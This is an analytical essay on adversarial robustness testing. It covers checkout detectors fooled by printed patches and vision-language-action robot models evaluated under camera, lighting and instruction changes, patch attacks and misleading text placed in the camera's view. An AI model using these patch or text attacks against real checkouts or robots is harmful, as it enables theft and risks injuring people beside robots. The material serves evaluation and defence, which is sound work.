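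One reply is that these figures come mostly from checkouts with barcode scanners. Where a camera identifies the products, swapping a barcode achieves nothing, so thieves will look for another method. According to Convenience Store, retailers expect shoppers to adapt to better detection by switching barcodes or stacking items. *Retail Theft Evolves as Shoplifting Declines but Fraud Schemes Evolve* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that shoplifting in the United States fell by 12.4 per cent in 2025 while fraud increased, though this shows only that the mix of crimes changes.

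But stacking is a bad example of why shops should worry about patches. No camera above the counter can see a razor under a cereal box, whatever network the shop uses, and the customer can call it an accident. Thieves who give up on barcodes will probably try stacking first.

A better reply is that one person with the right expertise could compute a patch and thousands could print it, whereas stacking skills don't need to spread this way. The 74 per cent success rate against a retrained detector makes this conceivable for a chain that uses the same public design in every branch, but the low transfer rates make it unlikely elsewhere, at least with the methods tested so far.

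The best reason to run a patch test is to find out whether ordinary discount stickers hide products from the detector, rather than to prevent theft. If noise patches can hide a third to two-thirds of snacks in digital images, a yellow discount sticker might do something similar, and shops apply thousands of them. The physical noise test suggests that the problem may be small for some detectors. A shop can check its own system by putting its stickers on products and scanning them.

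### Testing with whole baskets and real prices

A patch test for a checkout should therefore use complete baskets and compare at least three versions of each: without an extra sticker, with a plain sticker, and with an adversarial patch of the same size in the same place. Checkout accuracy, the share of completely correct bills, gives the first score. The second is the money the shop loses. If basket $i$ contains $G_{i,k}$ items of product $k$, the bill lists $P_{i,k}$ of them, and each costs $\pi_k$, the average undercharge over $N$ baskets is

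$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\left(0,\; \sum_{k} \pi_k\,(G_{i,k} - P_{i,k})\right)$$

Swapping $G$ and $P$ gives the average overcharge. Overcharges and undercharges need separate columns because a customer who pays too much will complain, and the shop can't keep that money to cover its losses from undercharging others.

Suppose an evaluator tests a plain sticker and three adversarial patches, each on 100 baskets containing a €20 bottle of wine, and the software makes no mistakes with the other products. The plain sticker hides the wine six times and makes the software label it as a €25 bottle twice. The hiding patch hides the wine 40 times. The altering patch makes the software label the wine as €2 milk 30 times and hides it ten times. The universal patch changes the label to a €5 product 20 times and to a €26 product 40 times.

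| Sticker on the wine | Correct bills | Undercharge per basket | Overcharge per basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | €0.00 | €0.00 |
| Plain | 92% | €1.20 | €0.10 |
| Hiding patch | 60% | €8.00 | €0.00 |
| Altering patch | 60% | €7.40 | €0.00 |
| Universal patch | 40% | €3.00 | €2.40 |

Of the three attacks, the universal patch causes errors in the most bills but costs the shop the least money. It would rank as the most dangerous if checkout accuracy were the only measure.

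Thieves won't choose products at random, so an evaluator should report the most expensive products that a patch can hide and the cheapest labels that it can produce, as well as the average. Patches computed on the shop's own network show the worst case, such as an attack by an employee with access to the software. Patches computed on a popular public detector better represent the threat from ordinary customers.

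The test should also cover the whole checkout, including its scales, item counts and staff, and allow for second attempts. If the screen shows a running total, a customer can see that the patch has failed, take the bottle back and try it at another angle. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 66 per cent of the time. Hofman and colleagues argue that repeated thefts make an alarm much more likely to catch the thief. That holds if the risk is independent each time, but a patch that didn't set off the alarm on one bottle of wine probably won't set it off on the next.

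A shop still has to guess how many customers would try a hiding patch, but it can calculate how many attempts would matter. In the example, the hiding patch costs the shop €6.80 more per basket than a plain sticker. The shop would lose as much to the patch as the retailers in Hopkins's study lose to missed scans if there were between 4 and 18 such attempts in every 1,000 transactions.

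## Robots in changed scenes

A robot's movements change what its cameras record next, whereas a basket stays the same when checkout software misreads it. A robot's small mistake can therefore grow into a failed task unless the robot corrects it. For this reason, *STRONG-VLA* (2026) argues that evaluators should measure whether the robot completes the whole task rather than the accuracy of each prediction.

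### One attempt to move a bowl

Suppose someone tells a robot arm to pick up the black bowl next to the cookie box and put it on the plate. One camera stands beside the table and another is on the arm's wrist. A VLA model such as π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, turns the instruction and the camera images into a short series of movements. The arm carries them out, the cameras take new images, and the model outputs the next series. The system in *Leap-VLA* (2026) does this every half second. Over many rounds, the arm moves above the bowl, lowers the gripper, closes it, lifts the bowl and releases it over the plate.

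If someone bumps the camera beside the table and turns it by 5 degrees, the bowl, a metre away, appears almost 9 centimetres to one side of where it appeared before. The model learned from demonstrations filmed with a fixed camera, so it may send the arm to the wrong place, where the gripper misses the bowl or knocks it over.

The wrist camera still shows the bowl from close up, so the arm could in principle correct its course. But *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu et al., 2025) points out that training demonstrations rarely include recoveries. People recording them usually pick up the bowl on the first try, so the model has hardly any examples of what to do after a miss. The paper also describes an arm with a blurred view that kept trying to grasp a piece of bread after putting it on the plate.

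Guo and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that errors build up with the square of a task's length when a model learns only from fixed recordings, but in proportion to its length when the model can practise. Suppose a robot has a chance $\epsilon$ of straying off course at each of $T$ steps. If it never recovers, the average number of steps it spends off course is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^t\right] \approx \frac{\epsilon T^2}{2}$$

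If a robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance ($\epsilon$) of going off course at each step and never recovers, it would spend on average about 5 steps off course in a 100-step task and 19 in a 200-step task. If it got back on course after five steps, it would average only about half a step off course in the shorter task and one step in the longer one.

### Finding the way with a damaged camera

*ROBUSTNAV* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) tested simulated robots in 15 flats they had not trained in. In one task, the robot had to reach given coordinates using a sensor that reported its position and heading. In the other, it had to find an object, such as a television, without that sensor.

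The researchers applied seven visual disturbances and four movement disturbances. The movement disturbances were a constant error in the robot's steps or turns, a random error at each step, a drift to one side, and a motor failure that stopped the robot from turning in one direction, left or right. For comparison, they applied the same visual disturbances to ordinary photographs and tested an image classifier of the type the robots used for vision. The table gives the classifier's accuracy and the robots' success rates.

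| Condition | Classifier | Reach coordinates | Find object | Reach coordinates, with depth sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 69.76% | 98.82% | 31.05% | 98.54% |
| Low light | 35.76% | 94.36% | 10.78% | 99.45% |
| Motion blur | 10.11% | 95.72% | 10.59% | 99.36% |
| Cracked lens | 57.71% | 82.07% | 7.21% | 95.72% |
| Out of focus | 9.39% | 75.89% | 5.02% | 99.09% |
| Speckle noise | 7.79% | 67.42% | 9.04% | 98.73% |
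| Narrower view | 45.44% | 42.49% | 9.77% | 89.08% |
| Dirt or drops on lens | 19.73% | 33.58% | 6.76% | 98.91% |
| Drift to one side | – | 95.72% | 29.68% | 93.36% |
| Motor failure | – | 20.56% | 4.20% | 20.56% |

Motion blur made the classifier much less accurate but hardly affected the robot navigating to set coordinates. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that visual disturbances do not affect acting robots in the same way as systems that recognize still images, and that methods for making classifiers robust may not work for these robots.

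Part of the difference comes from the task. A robot that already knows where its goal is needs the camera mainly to avoid obstacles. Motion blur reduced successes by two-thirds for the robot that had to recognise an object. But even for this robot, the classifier's results were a poor guide, because the cracked lens harmed the classifier least and was among the worst disturbances for finding objects.

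These robots could correct some movement errors but not others. A drifting robot still reached its target coordinates almost every time, though by a longer route. A robot that couldn't turn left usually failed, even though it could have turned right until it faced the same way.

The depth data in the last column stayed clean while the camera images got worse, so these figures show how much a second sensor helps when it still works. The networks are old, and the absolute numbers are mainly of historical interest.

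### How LIBERO-Plus changes a scene

Much of the current work on robot arms uses LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks from 2023. It has four suites of ten tasks. Three suites vary the layout, the objects or the goal, and the fourth varies all three in longer tasks. Many models complete over 95 per cent of the tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the standard training and test settings often inflate such scores.

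Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, which appeared at the CVPR conference in 2026, altered LIBERO's scenes in seven ways:

| Change | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Camera | Moves the outside camera up to twice as far away, swings it 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, or turns it by 2 to 10 degrees |
| Starting position | Starts the arm with its joints at different angles |
| Layout | Adds unfamiliar objects or moves the target |
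| Instruction | Rewrites the instruction, for instance calling a plate "the flat surface used for holding food" |
| Light | Changes its colour, direction, highlights and shadows |
| Background | Changes the texture of the walls, floor or table |
| Sensor noise | Adds blur, fog or the distortion of textured glass |

To build LIBERO-Plus, the researchers generated 14,000 variants, 500 for each combination of suite and kind of change. They tested several models on these variants and removed the ones that most models solved. After balancing the subtypes, they had 10,030 tasks, and a model attempts each task once. Because the filtering removed easier variants, a model's score on LIBERO-Plus is probably lower than its success rate would be in randomly altered scenes.

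They then graded the tasks by running four models. Level 1 contains the tasks that all four completed, and level 5 contains those that none did. *Leap-VLA* tested a newer system, which completed 80.4 per cent of level 1 and 53.3 per cent of level 5. The levels therefore reflect what was difficult for those four models, along with some chance, and are a weaker guide to what is difficult for others.

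### The fall from 95 per cent

Fei and colleagues tested ten models, and the table shows the success rates of six of them, in per cent. OpenVLA is an open-source VLA model, and OpenVLA-OFT is a faster and more accurate successor.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Start | Instruction | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
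| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

The paper's headline result is a fall in success rate from 95 per cent to below 30 under "modest perturbations". This describes π0 well, but of all ten models, six fell below 30 per cent with a changed camera and three with a changed starting position. "Modest" also understates a camera shift that may have reached 75 degrees around the table. Results at several strengths are more informative. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), the success rate of GR00T-N1.7, a more recent model, was 63 per cent with a small camera shift, 46 with a medium one and 29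 with a large one.

The wrist camera accounts for much of the difference between models. OpenVLA-OFT completed 59.7 per cent of the camera tasks with a wrist camera and 16.8 per cent without one. When the researchers blacked out the outside camera, three models with wrist cameras still completed 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 per cent of their tasks. The camera test moves only the outside camera, so these models keep one undisturbed view, much as the robots in RobustNav kept a clean depth sensor. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) moved each camera separately. At the strongest setting, eight models averaged 44.8 per cent with the outside camera in a new position and 89.0 per cent with the wrist camera mounted differently.

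The layout scores also combine the effects of adding objects to the table and moving the target. Extra objects made little difference to several models, but moving the target caused a large drop in performance. Fei and colleagues infer that these models had learned where the target usually is rather than what it looks like.

### Whether the models follow instructions

Rewording the instruction caused an average loss of 25.3 percentage points, the second-smallest of the seven changes. The models may process paraphrases correctly, or they may not use the instruction much.

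The researchers gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, and its success rate on the object suite hardly changed. They then named a different object in the same scene, for example asking for butter where the training demonstrations had always picked up the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually fetched the soup. The researchers conclude that almost all the models ignore instructions completely.

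How much a model relies on the instruction depends on whether the scene already reveals the task. In much of LIBERO's training data, each scene appears with only one task, so a model can do well without the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) describes this as a shortcut that standard training encourages. In the goal suite, all ten tasks share the same objects and layout, so a model needs the instruction to tell them apart. The table compares OpenVLA-OFT's results with reworded instructions to results for π0.5, the successor to π0. The π0.5 results come from *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something".

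| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT, reworded | π0.5, "do something" |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 80.5% | 47.8% |
| Object | 99.0% | 56.2% |
| Goal | 53.2% | 10.8% |
| Long | 87.0% | 72.8% |

On the goal suite, π0.5 did about as well as a robot that picked one of the ten tasks at random. So it uses the instruction when the picture doesn't show which task to do. Rewording the instruction also hurt OpenVLA-OFT by far the most on this suite.

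A robot that ignores instructions gets a perfect score on a test that only rewords them. Evaluators should also test it with instructions that differ in meaning, in a scene where several tasks are possible. A kitchen robot that fetches the usual knife when asked for a spoon is a bigger worry than one confused by an unusual word for "plate".

### Several changes at once

A robot in a new room faces a different background, different light and a different camera position together. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 attempts per pair. If two changes acted independently, the success rate with both would be

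$$s_{ij} = \frac{s_i\, s_j}{s_0}$$

where $s_0$ is the rate in the unchanged scene and $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the rates with one change. The paper's measure of interaction, a covariance, is negative exactly when the real rate is lower than this.

The model completed 97.1 per cent of tasks in the unchanged scene, 85.75 per cent with a new background and 57.30 per cent with a changed camera. If the two changes affected success independently, it would complete 50.6 per cent with both, but it completed only 37.70 per cent. With a changed camera and a changed starting position, it completed 19.05 per cent, against a prediction of 23.1 per cent. Testing one change at a time therefore overestimates how well the model will perform in a new room, where several things change at once.

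Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *LIBERO-X*, a test with five levels, each of which keeps the changes from the level below and adds another. They recorded new training data because LIBERO-Plus reuses LIBERO's original arm movements. People operated a simulated arm with a virtual-reality headset and recorded 2,520 demonstrations of 600 tasks in 100 scenes. Because each scene has about six tasks, a model can no longer identify the task from the picture alone. Five models were trained on these data before the test.

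| Level | What it adds | Average of five models | π0.5 | Share of the average lost since the previous level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Objects slightly moved | 39.4% | 65.2% | – |
| 2 | Objects moved further | 29.6% | 53.2% | 25% |
| 3 | Objects swapped, irrelevant ones added | 17.0% | 36.0% | 43% |
| 4 | New colours, sizes and objects | 11.5% | 24.1% | 32% |
| 5 | Reworded instruction | 8.2% | 18.0% | 28% |

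The results agree with LIBERO-Plus that rearranging the objects does great damage, but the wording of instructions matters more in LIBERO-X. Rewording them at level 5 lowered the success rate by 3.3 points, which Wang and colleagues call modest. The models were completing only 11.5 per cent of tasks before the rewording, however, so they lost more than a quarter of their remaining successes, a slightly larger share than they lost to the larger movements at level 2. LIBERO-X's scenes make the instruction necessary, which may explain the difference from LIBERO-Plus.

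LIBERO-X's levels don't include changes of camera or starting position, the two changes that lowered success most in LIBERO-Plus. It also stops each attempt at 1.1 times the average human time, so that robots can't succeed by repeated trial and error. Success rates rose as the researchers relaxed the limit to about 1.3 times and then levelled off, so some robots failed only because they needed a little longer. Whether a slow recovery should count as a success depends on the job, and a second try is probably acceptable when a robot is clearing a table.

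LIBERO-Gen, another benchmark from 2026, groups its tests into three tiers by how far they depart from the training data. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* describes the tiers as scenes like those in training, new combinations of familiar elements, and scenes from a different domain. π0.5 did best, as it did on LIBERO-X. In the combination tier, it scored 64.0 per cent on spatial combinations but only 21.2 per cent on task combinations. As with LIBERO-Plus, the paper also reports high-scoring models that don't react when the meaning changes but break down when something trivial changes.

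### Training against 17 disturbances

Guo and colleagues, whose work appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, tried to make π0 more robust by training it on disturbed data. They tested 17 disturbances, which cover the movement commands, the camera images, the surroundings and the instruction. In essence, their method minimises the sum of three errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(o, a) + \max_{\|\delta\| \le 0.03} \ell(o, a+\delta) + \ell(\omega(o), a)$$

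Here $o$ is what the model receives (images and instruction), $a$ is the demonstrated movement, and $\ell$ measures how badly the model's output fits that movement. The second term adds the small movement error $\delta$ that makes the fit worst. The third disturbs the input with $\omega$ but still measures the fit against the original movement, because adding speckles to a picture of a bowl doesn't change where the bowl is.

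At each training step, the software has to choose one disturbance. It takes the one with the highest value of

$$r_i + \sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_i}}$$

where $r_i$ is how much disturbance $i$ has recently increased the error, $n$ is the number of steps so far, and $n_i$ is how often the software has already chosen it. This favours the most harmful disturbances but keeps trying the others. It mattered a good deal, as the average success rate was 7.3 points lower without it.

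The table averages the results within each group.

| Disturbed part | Number of disturbances | π0 | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement commands | 5 | 44.5% | 53.3% |
| Camera images | 6 | 62.6% | 90.0% |
| Surroundings | 3 | 74.8% | 76.9% |
| Instruction | 3 | 80.9% | 88.5% |
| All | 17 | 62.6% | 76.6% |

The cost in undisturbed scenes was half a point (95.5 per cent, down from 96.0).

The paper calls movement commands the most fragile part of the system because applying noise of 5 per cent of the largest possible value to them made π0 fail every time, while applying it to the inputs did much less harm. It is hard to compare 5 per cent of a movement with 5 per cent of a pixel's brightness, so the ranking doesn't mean much.

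RobustVLA also leaves out camera movement, the change that hurt π0 most in the outside view. Its tests rotate the flat picture by up to 20 degrees or shift it by up to 15 per cent, and π0 still completed 73.3 and 74.6 per cent of its tasks, respectively. When LIBERO-Plus moved the camera itself, π0 completed 15.8 per cent. The changes differ in size, but they also differ in kind, because moving a camera changes which side of the bowl is visible and what stands in front of it, while rotating or shifting a flat picture does not.

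### Robustness or familiarity with the test

RobustVLA's largest gain was on dead pixels, where the success rate rose from 20.8 to 93.8 per cent. The paper names only one disturbance as absent from training, an external force that simulates a push on the arm. Under that force, the success rate rose from 37.1 to 40.8 per cent.

The versions with parts of the training removed give a fairer picture of how well robustness carries over from one kind of disturbance to another. Training only on disturbed inputs raised the average for disturbed movements by 4 points. Training only on disturbed movements doubled the success rate with dead pixels, which Guo and colleagues present as evidence that robustness spreads. But it also made the model worse with rotated, shifted and recoloured images, and its average over all six image disturbances was 62.0 per cent, no better than π0's. Guo and colleagues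 also found that BYOVLA, an earlier method that edits distracting details out of images, helped a little with image disturbances but not at all with other kinds of disturbance.

LIBERO-Plus shows the same pattern. Fei and colleagues replayed LIBERO's demonstrations in altered scenes and retrained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful replays. The training cameras differed from the test cameras by 5 degrees, and success with a changed camera rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent. Success with changed starting positions, which the training data did not include, rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent.

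Wang and colleagues then used LIBERO-X to test a model trained on the LIBERO-Plus data. It completed 0.9 per cent of level 1, while the same design trained on LIBERO-X's data completed 29.0 per cent. They attribute the gap to the greater variety of movements in their demonstrations. They may be right, but level 1 closely resembles LIBERO-X's training scenes, which gave the second model an advantage. The comparison shows that robustness to altered LIBERO scenes does not help with unfamiliar tasks, but not which dataset gives a model more general skills. That would require a test that resembles neither dataset.

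Newer systems that haven't trained on LIBERO-Plus data are better evidence of general progress. The table gives success rates on the full benchmark. The figures for ABot-M0 come from *RoboSeed* (2026) and those for MachEmbodied-U0 from *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026).

| System | Trained on LIBERO-Plus data | Camera | Starting position | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | No | 13.8% | 6.0% | 53.6% |
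| OpenVLA-OFT | No | 56.4% | 31.9% | 69.6% |
| Leap-VLA | No | 77.2% | 68.4% | 69.2% |
| ABot-M0 | No | 65.7% | 60.8% | 80.0% |
| MachEmbodied-U0 | No | 70.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, jointly trained on all suites | Yes | 92.8% | 30.3% | 79.5% |

π0.5 also belongs near the top. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives it 84.6 per cent, though this appears to be a plain average of the seven categories, which is slightly more generous than counting all tasks equally.

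ABot-M0, MachEmbodied-U0 and the retrained OpenVLA-OFT have similar total scores but would suit different workplaces. The retrained model would be a poor choice where the camera is fixed to the wall and the arm starts each task wherever the last one left it. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a system with the opposite strengths and weaknesses, which completed 96.2 per cent of tasks with changed starting positions but only 60.9 per cent with a changed camera. Buyers should ask for the score for each type of disturbance and a list of the disturbances the developer used in training.

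Relying on familiar scenes isn't always a fault, because a company that installs a robot in one kitchen can let it practise there. In RobustNav, a limited amount of practice with feedback raised the success rate with a dirty lens from 33.58 to 91.81 per cent. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) found that after a change of viewpoint, realigning the model's visual features was enough to make it work again without changing the part that controls the arm, so the grasping skill was still intact. An installer could therefore test a robot both before and after such an adjustment, as long as the report makes clear which result is which.

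### Tests on real arms

Guo and colleagues also tested RobustVLA on a real robot arm with four tasks, such as putting bread on a plate. The systems learned each task from 25 demonstrations and then completed it every time in an undisturbed scene. The researchers disturbed the scene with neon light and extra objects, miscalibrated the motors, added noise to the images, and gave spoken instructions that included dialect and irrelevant remarks. Each system tried each task ten times under each of these four groups of disturbances, for a total of 160 attempts. RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than π0's.

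That is far more than the 14 points in simulation, probably because 25 demonstrations were too few for π0 to learn from without memorising them. On one task, picking up a bowl, the researchers tried more:

| Demonstrations | π0 | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 37.5% | 92.5% |
| 50 | 60.0% | 92.5% |
| 100 | 65.0% | 95.0% |

More demonstrations still left a gap of 30 points, down from 55, so the method seems to do something that extra data alone doesn't. But the researchers left pushes out of the real tests because pushing the arm might have damaged it. Pushes were the only disturbance named as absent from training, and they are likely when people work beside a robot.

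The supplement to *LIBERO-Plus* describes a smaller experiment in which a real robot arm picked up cookies. The arm succeeded in 66.7 per cent of undisturbed attempts, 40.0 per cent with a changed starting position, and 26.7 per cent with either a changed camera or a changed background. In simulation, background changes had been among the least harmful. The success rates at each level of difficulty are all multiples of 20 per cent, which suggests that each rate is based on only five attempts, so one more success could have changed the order.

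In 2025, Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 by having it tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Its success on some of these tasks shows that a VLA model can work in an unfamiliar room, though the worst LIBERO-Plus results might suggest otherwise. But a new home changes the light, furniture and objects all at once, so if the robot drops a plate, its builders can't tell from the test which change caused the mistake.

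## Attacks on robots that work with people

LIBERO-Plus used software to select the changes to each scene. In a real kitchen or workshop, anyone who walks in can change what the robot's cameras record, and a few of them may want the robot to fail.

A visitor can put an unfamiliar object on the table, leave a printed pattern or a written label in view of the camera, or give the robot an instruction. None of this requires access to the robot's software, and the visitor can watch what happens and try again. If the robot learns from the people around it, a malicious teacher could also give it the wrong names for objects. Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017) mention this attack in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* but didn't test it.

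Other attacks need technical access or equipment. *ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that someone tampers with the images inside the camera, in the robot's memory or on their way to a cloud server. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues) studies physical attacks on the sensors of VLA robots. These results are of little use for judging what a visitor with a printer could do.

An attack on a robot that has been asked for a cup of tea might make it stop halfway, bring a knife instead, or swing the hot tea past the person's face. Testers should count failed tasks, wrong tasks and risks to people separately, because they can occur together and a robot can endanger someone while still completing its task. Stalling is usually the mildest outcome, but not if the robot was bringing someone's medicine.

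### Recognition attacks and sequences of views

Melis and colleagues attacked the vision system of iCub, a humanoid research robot that learns to recognise objects people show it. A ready-made image network turns each picture into 4,096 numbers, and a small classifier uses these to name the object. The researchers had full knowledge of both the network and the classifier. They used pictures of 28 objects, including several similar cups, and an easier set of seven objects.

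The researchers increased the permitted change to the picture in steps and measured recognition accuracy at each one. An evaluator learns more from this than from the smallest change that causes an error, because it also shows how quickly accuracy falls. The network was very sensitive to changes in particular directions. Random noise of a fixed size moved the 4,096 numbers by an average distance of 0.022, while an attack of the same size moved them by 2.386, over 100 times as far.

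As a defence, the robot did not name an object unlike any it had learned, and could ask a person instead. This helped, but larger changes to a picture made it look to the classifier like an ordinary example of another object. A stricter threshold caught more attacks but also rejected more unaltered pictures. Asking takes little effort when someone is nearby, so this defence suits an interactive robot better than a car. The researchers simulated a sticker on a bottle of detergent rather than testing a physical object, and no robot acted on the wrong name.

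A moving robot sees an object from several positions, so an attack that works from one angle may not be enough. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents*, tested simulated robots that moved through a house and answered questions about it, such as which room an object was in. Their attack, which was white-box for the main robot, found the three views that most influenced the answer and altered the surface textures of the objects in them.

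| Distance from the target at the start | No attack | Attack designed for still scenes | Attack on several views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 50.23% | 16.07% | 6.17% |
| 30 steps | 44.19% | 15.34% | 4.26% |
| 50 steps | 39.94% | 13.11% | 3.42% |

The figures are the share of questions answered correctly. The same textures still worked when the robot started somewhere else, and accuracy was 7 to 8 per cent. In a separate recognition task, accuracy fell from 89.91 to 18.32 per cent.

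Random noise also lowered accuracy considerably. In a smaller test with 110 questions, accuracy was 22.14 per cent with noise and 5.67 per cent with the attack. The attack was weaker when the simulator's original graphics software drew the scene, because the researchers had computed the textures with a different program. So printing the textures and photographing them in a real house would probably weaken the attack too.

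The researchers tried to make the robot stop too early, and the attack had more effect on longer journeys. When the robot started 50 steps from its target, it finished 46 per cent further away than it did without the attack. When it started 10 steps away, the attack made almost no difference because the journey was already short.

### Scoring movements instead of labels

An image classifier is either right or wrong, but a robot can reach for a bowl along many paths. OpenVLA describes each movement with seven numbers for position, rotation and the gripper, and picks each from 256 values. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, point out that neighbouring values differ by only about 0.007. An attack that shifted every choice to the next value would have a perfect success rate by the standards of image classification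 but would hardly change the arm's movement.

They therefore measure the size of the error, as a share of the largest error possible:

$$\mathrm{NAD} = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I} \frac{|a_i - a_i^*|}{d_i^{\max}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the model's value for component $i$ of the movement, $a_i^*$ is the correct value, $d_i^{\max}$ is the largest possible error, and $I$ is the number of components. NAD stands for normalised action discrepancy. If the allowed range is −1 to 1 and the correct value is 0.2, the largest possible error is 1.2. A model that outputs 0.5 is wrong by 0.3, which gives an NAD of 25 per cent.

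Even this isn't enough to judge a whole run. Twenty errors of one centimetre in the same direction leave the gripper 20 centimetres from the bowl, while twenty that alternate between left and right cancel out. Both runs have the same average error, so evaluators need to count completed tasks as well.

Huang and colleagues explain that if an attacker chooses a target movement at the start, it soon becomes useless because the robot and the person both move. In one comparison, their attack broke a safety rule in 10 per cent of runs when it pushed the arm in random directions, 30 per cent when it always used the same direction towards the person, and 50 per cent when it chose a new direction for each frame.

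### Patches against VLA models

Wang and colleagues computed patches with full knowledge of OpenVLA and tested them in LIBERO, with 500 runs in each of its four suites. The robot failed in 23.5 per cent of runs without a patch, 28.3 per cent with a patch of random noise, and 100 per cent with the strongest attack, so almost all of the effect came from the patch's pattern. An attack borrowed from image classification caused failures in 99.8 per cent of runs. Failure rates can't separate attacks once nearly every run fails. In a version of the test where both attacks had a failure rate of 99.8 per cent, the NAD was 14.1 per cent for the borrowed attack and 21.0 per cent for the new one.

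Software pasted these patches into parts of the camera image where they covered neither the robot nor the objects. The researchers also printed a patch and tested it on a real UR10e arm. In 100 attempts at three tasks, the attack succeeded just over 43 per cent of the time. It is hard to know how many of the robot's failures the pattern caused without a failure rate for the same arm with no patch or a random one.

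Some of the patches looked like the joints of a robot arm. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) offers an explanation, finding that such a patch makes the model detect robot-like features at the patch and suppresses them at the real arm. The robot's joint sensors still report the arm's true position, so a defence can check the camera's evidence against the sensor readings.

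Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026, *One Patch, Many Policies*) placed the patch in the simulated scene itself, as a flat square with 25-centimetre sides that objects and the arm could cover. They computed it on FastWAM, a world action model, which predicts both how the scene will change and what the arm should do, and then used it unchanged against four other models. The table gives success rates in LIBERO for one of their two patches.

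| Model | No patch | Random patch under the object | Computed patch under the object | Computed patch elsewhere on the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (known to the attacker) | 95.50% | 62.25% | 32.50% | 73.25–85.75% |
| LaWAM | 99.00% | 92.25% | 36.75% | 81.25–91.00% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50% | 86.00% | 38.75% | 74.75–90.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.50% | 50.00% | 78.00–87.00% |
| π0 | 93.00% | 76.25% | 26.00% | 50.50–82.50% |

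The pattern clearly transfers, since the computed patch did far more harm than the random one to all four unfamiliar models. For FastWAM, however, the random patch alone caused about half of the loss. A random patch under the object hurt FastWAM more than the computed patch did anywhere else on the table. A patterned placemat might therefore cause problems without any attacker, like a discount sticker in a shop, and is worth including in tests of natural disturbances.

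Moving the patch also changed which object the robot mishandled. In six tasks with two objects, the researchers put the patch under the second one. The robots completed only 2 to 3 per cent of the tasks, but in 87 to 90 per cent of the failed runs, they had dealt with the first object correctly. A failure rate alone would not show this control over what goes wrong. The researchers saw in the videos that most failures happened while the robot was handling the second object, but they didn't count how often it dropped the object or hit something else.

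There is less evidence about making a robot do a different task. *AttackVLA* (2025) compares attacks on three VLA models in simulation and on a real arm, and describes attacks that produce a long sequence of chosen actions as largely unexplored. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses natural-looking patches to push a model towards an action the attacker has chosen whenever the patch is in view. This falls well short of controlling a whole task, which may need hundreds of actions. Anyone the robot obeys doesn't need such an attack, because they can ask it to do a different task.

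### VLA-RISK: misleading text and impossible instructions

The benchmark *VLA-RISK* tests robots with attacks on their camera images and on their spoken or written instructions. It has 3,784 episodes in 296 scenarios, which cover simple handling tasks from LIBERO, choosing a painting from an indirect description, and driving. Each attack concerns an object, an action or a spatial relation. The visual attacks add text to the camera image that misnames an object, contradicts the requested action or indicates the wrong direction. The instruction attacks change a few words to make the request impossible, for example by giving an object two incompatible colours.

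The table gives OpenVLA's success rates in the LIBERO tasks.

| What the attack concerns | No attack | Misleading text in view | Impossible instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 72.5% | 31.0% | 55.0% |
| Action | 57.5% | 21.5% | 46.5% |
| Space | 82.0% | 39.0% | 71.0% |

*VLA-RISK* reports an average attack success rate of 38.91 per cent for misleading text and 63.99 per cent for instructions, and concludes that instructions do more damage. But the two figures measure opposite things. With $s_0$ as the success rate without an attack and $s$ as the rate with one, the formulas are

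$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{vision}} = \frac{s_0 - s}{s_0} \qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{instruction}} = \frac{s}{s_0}$$

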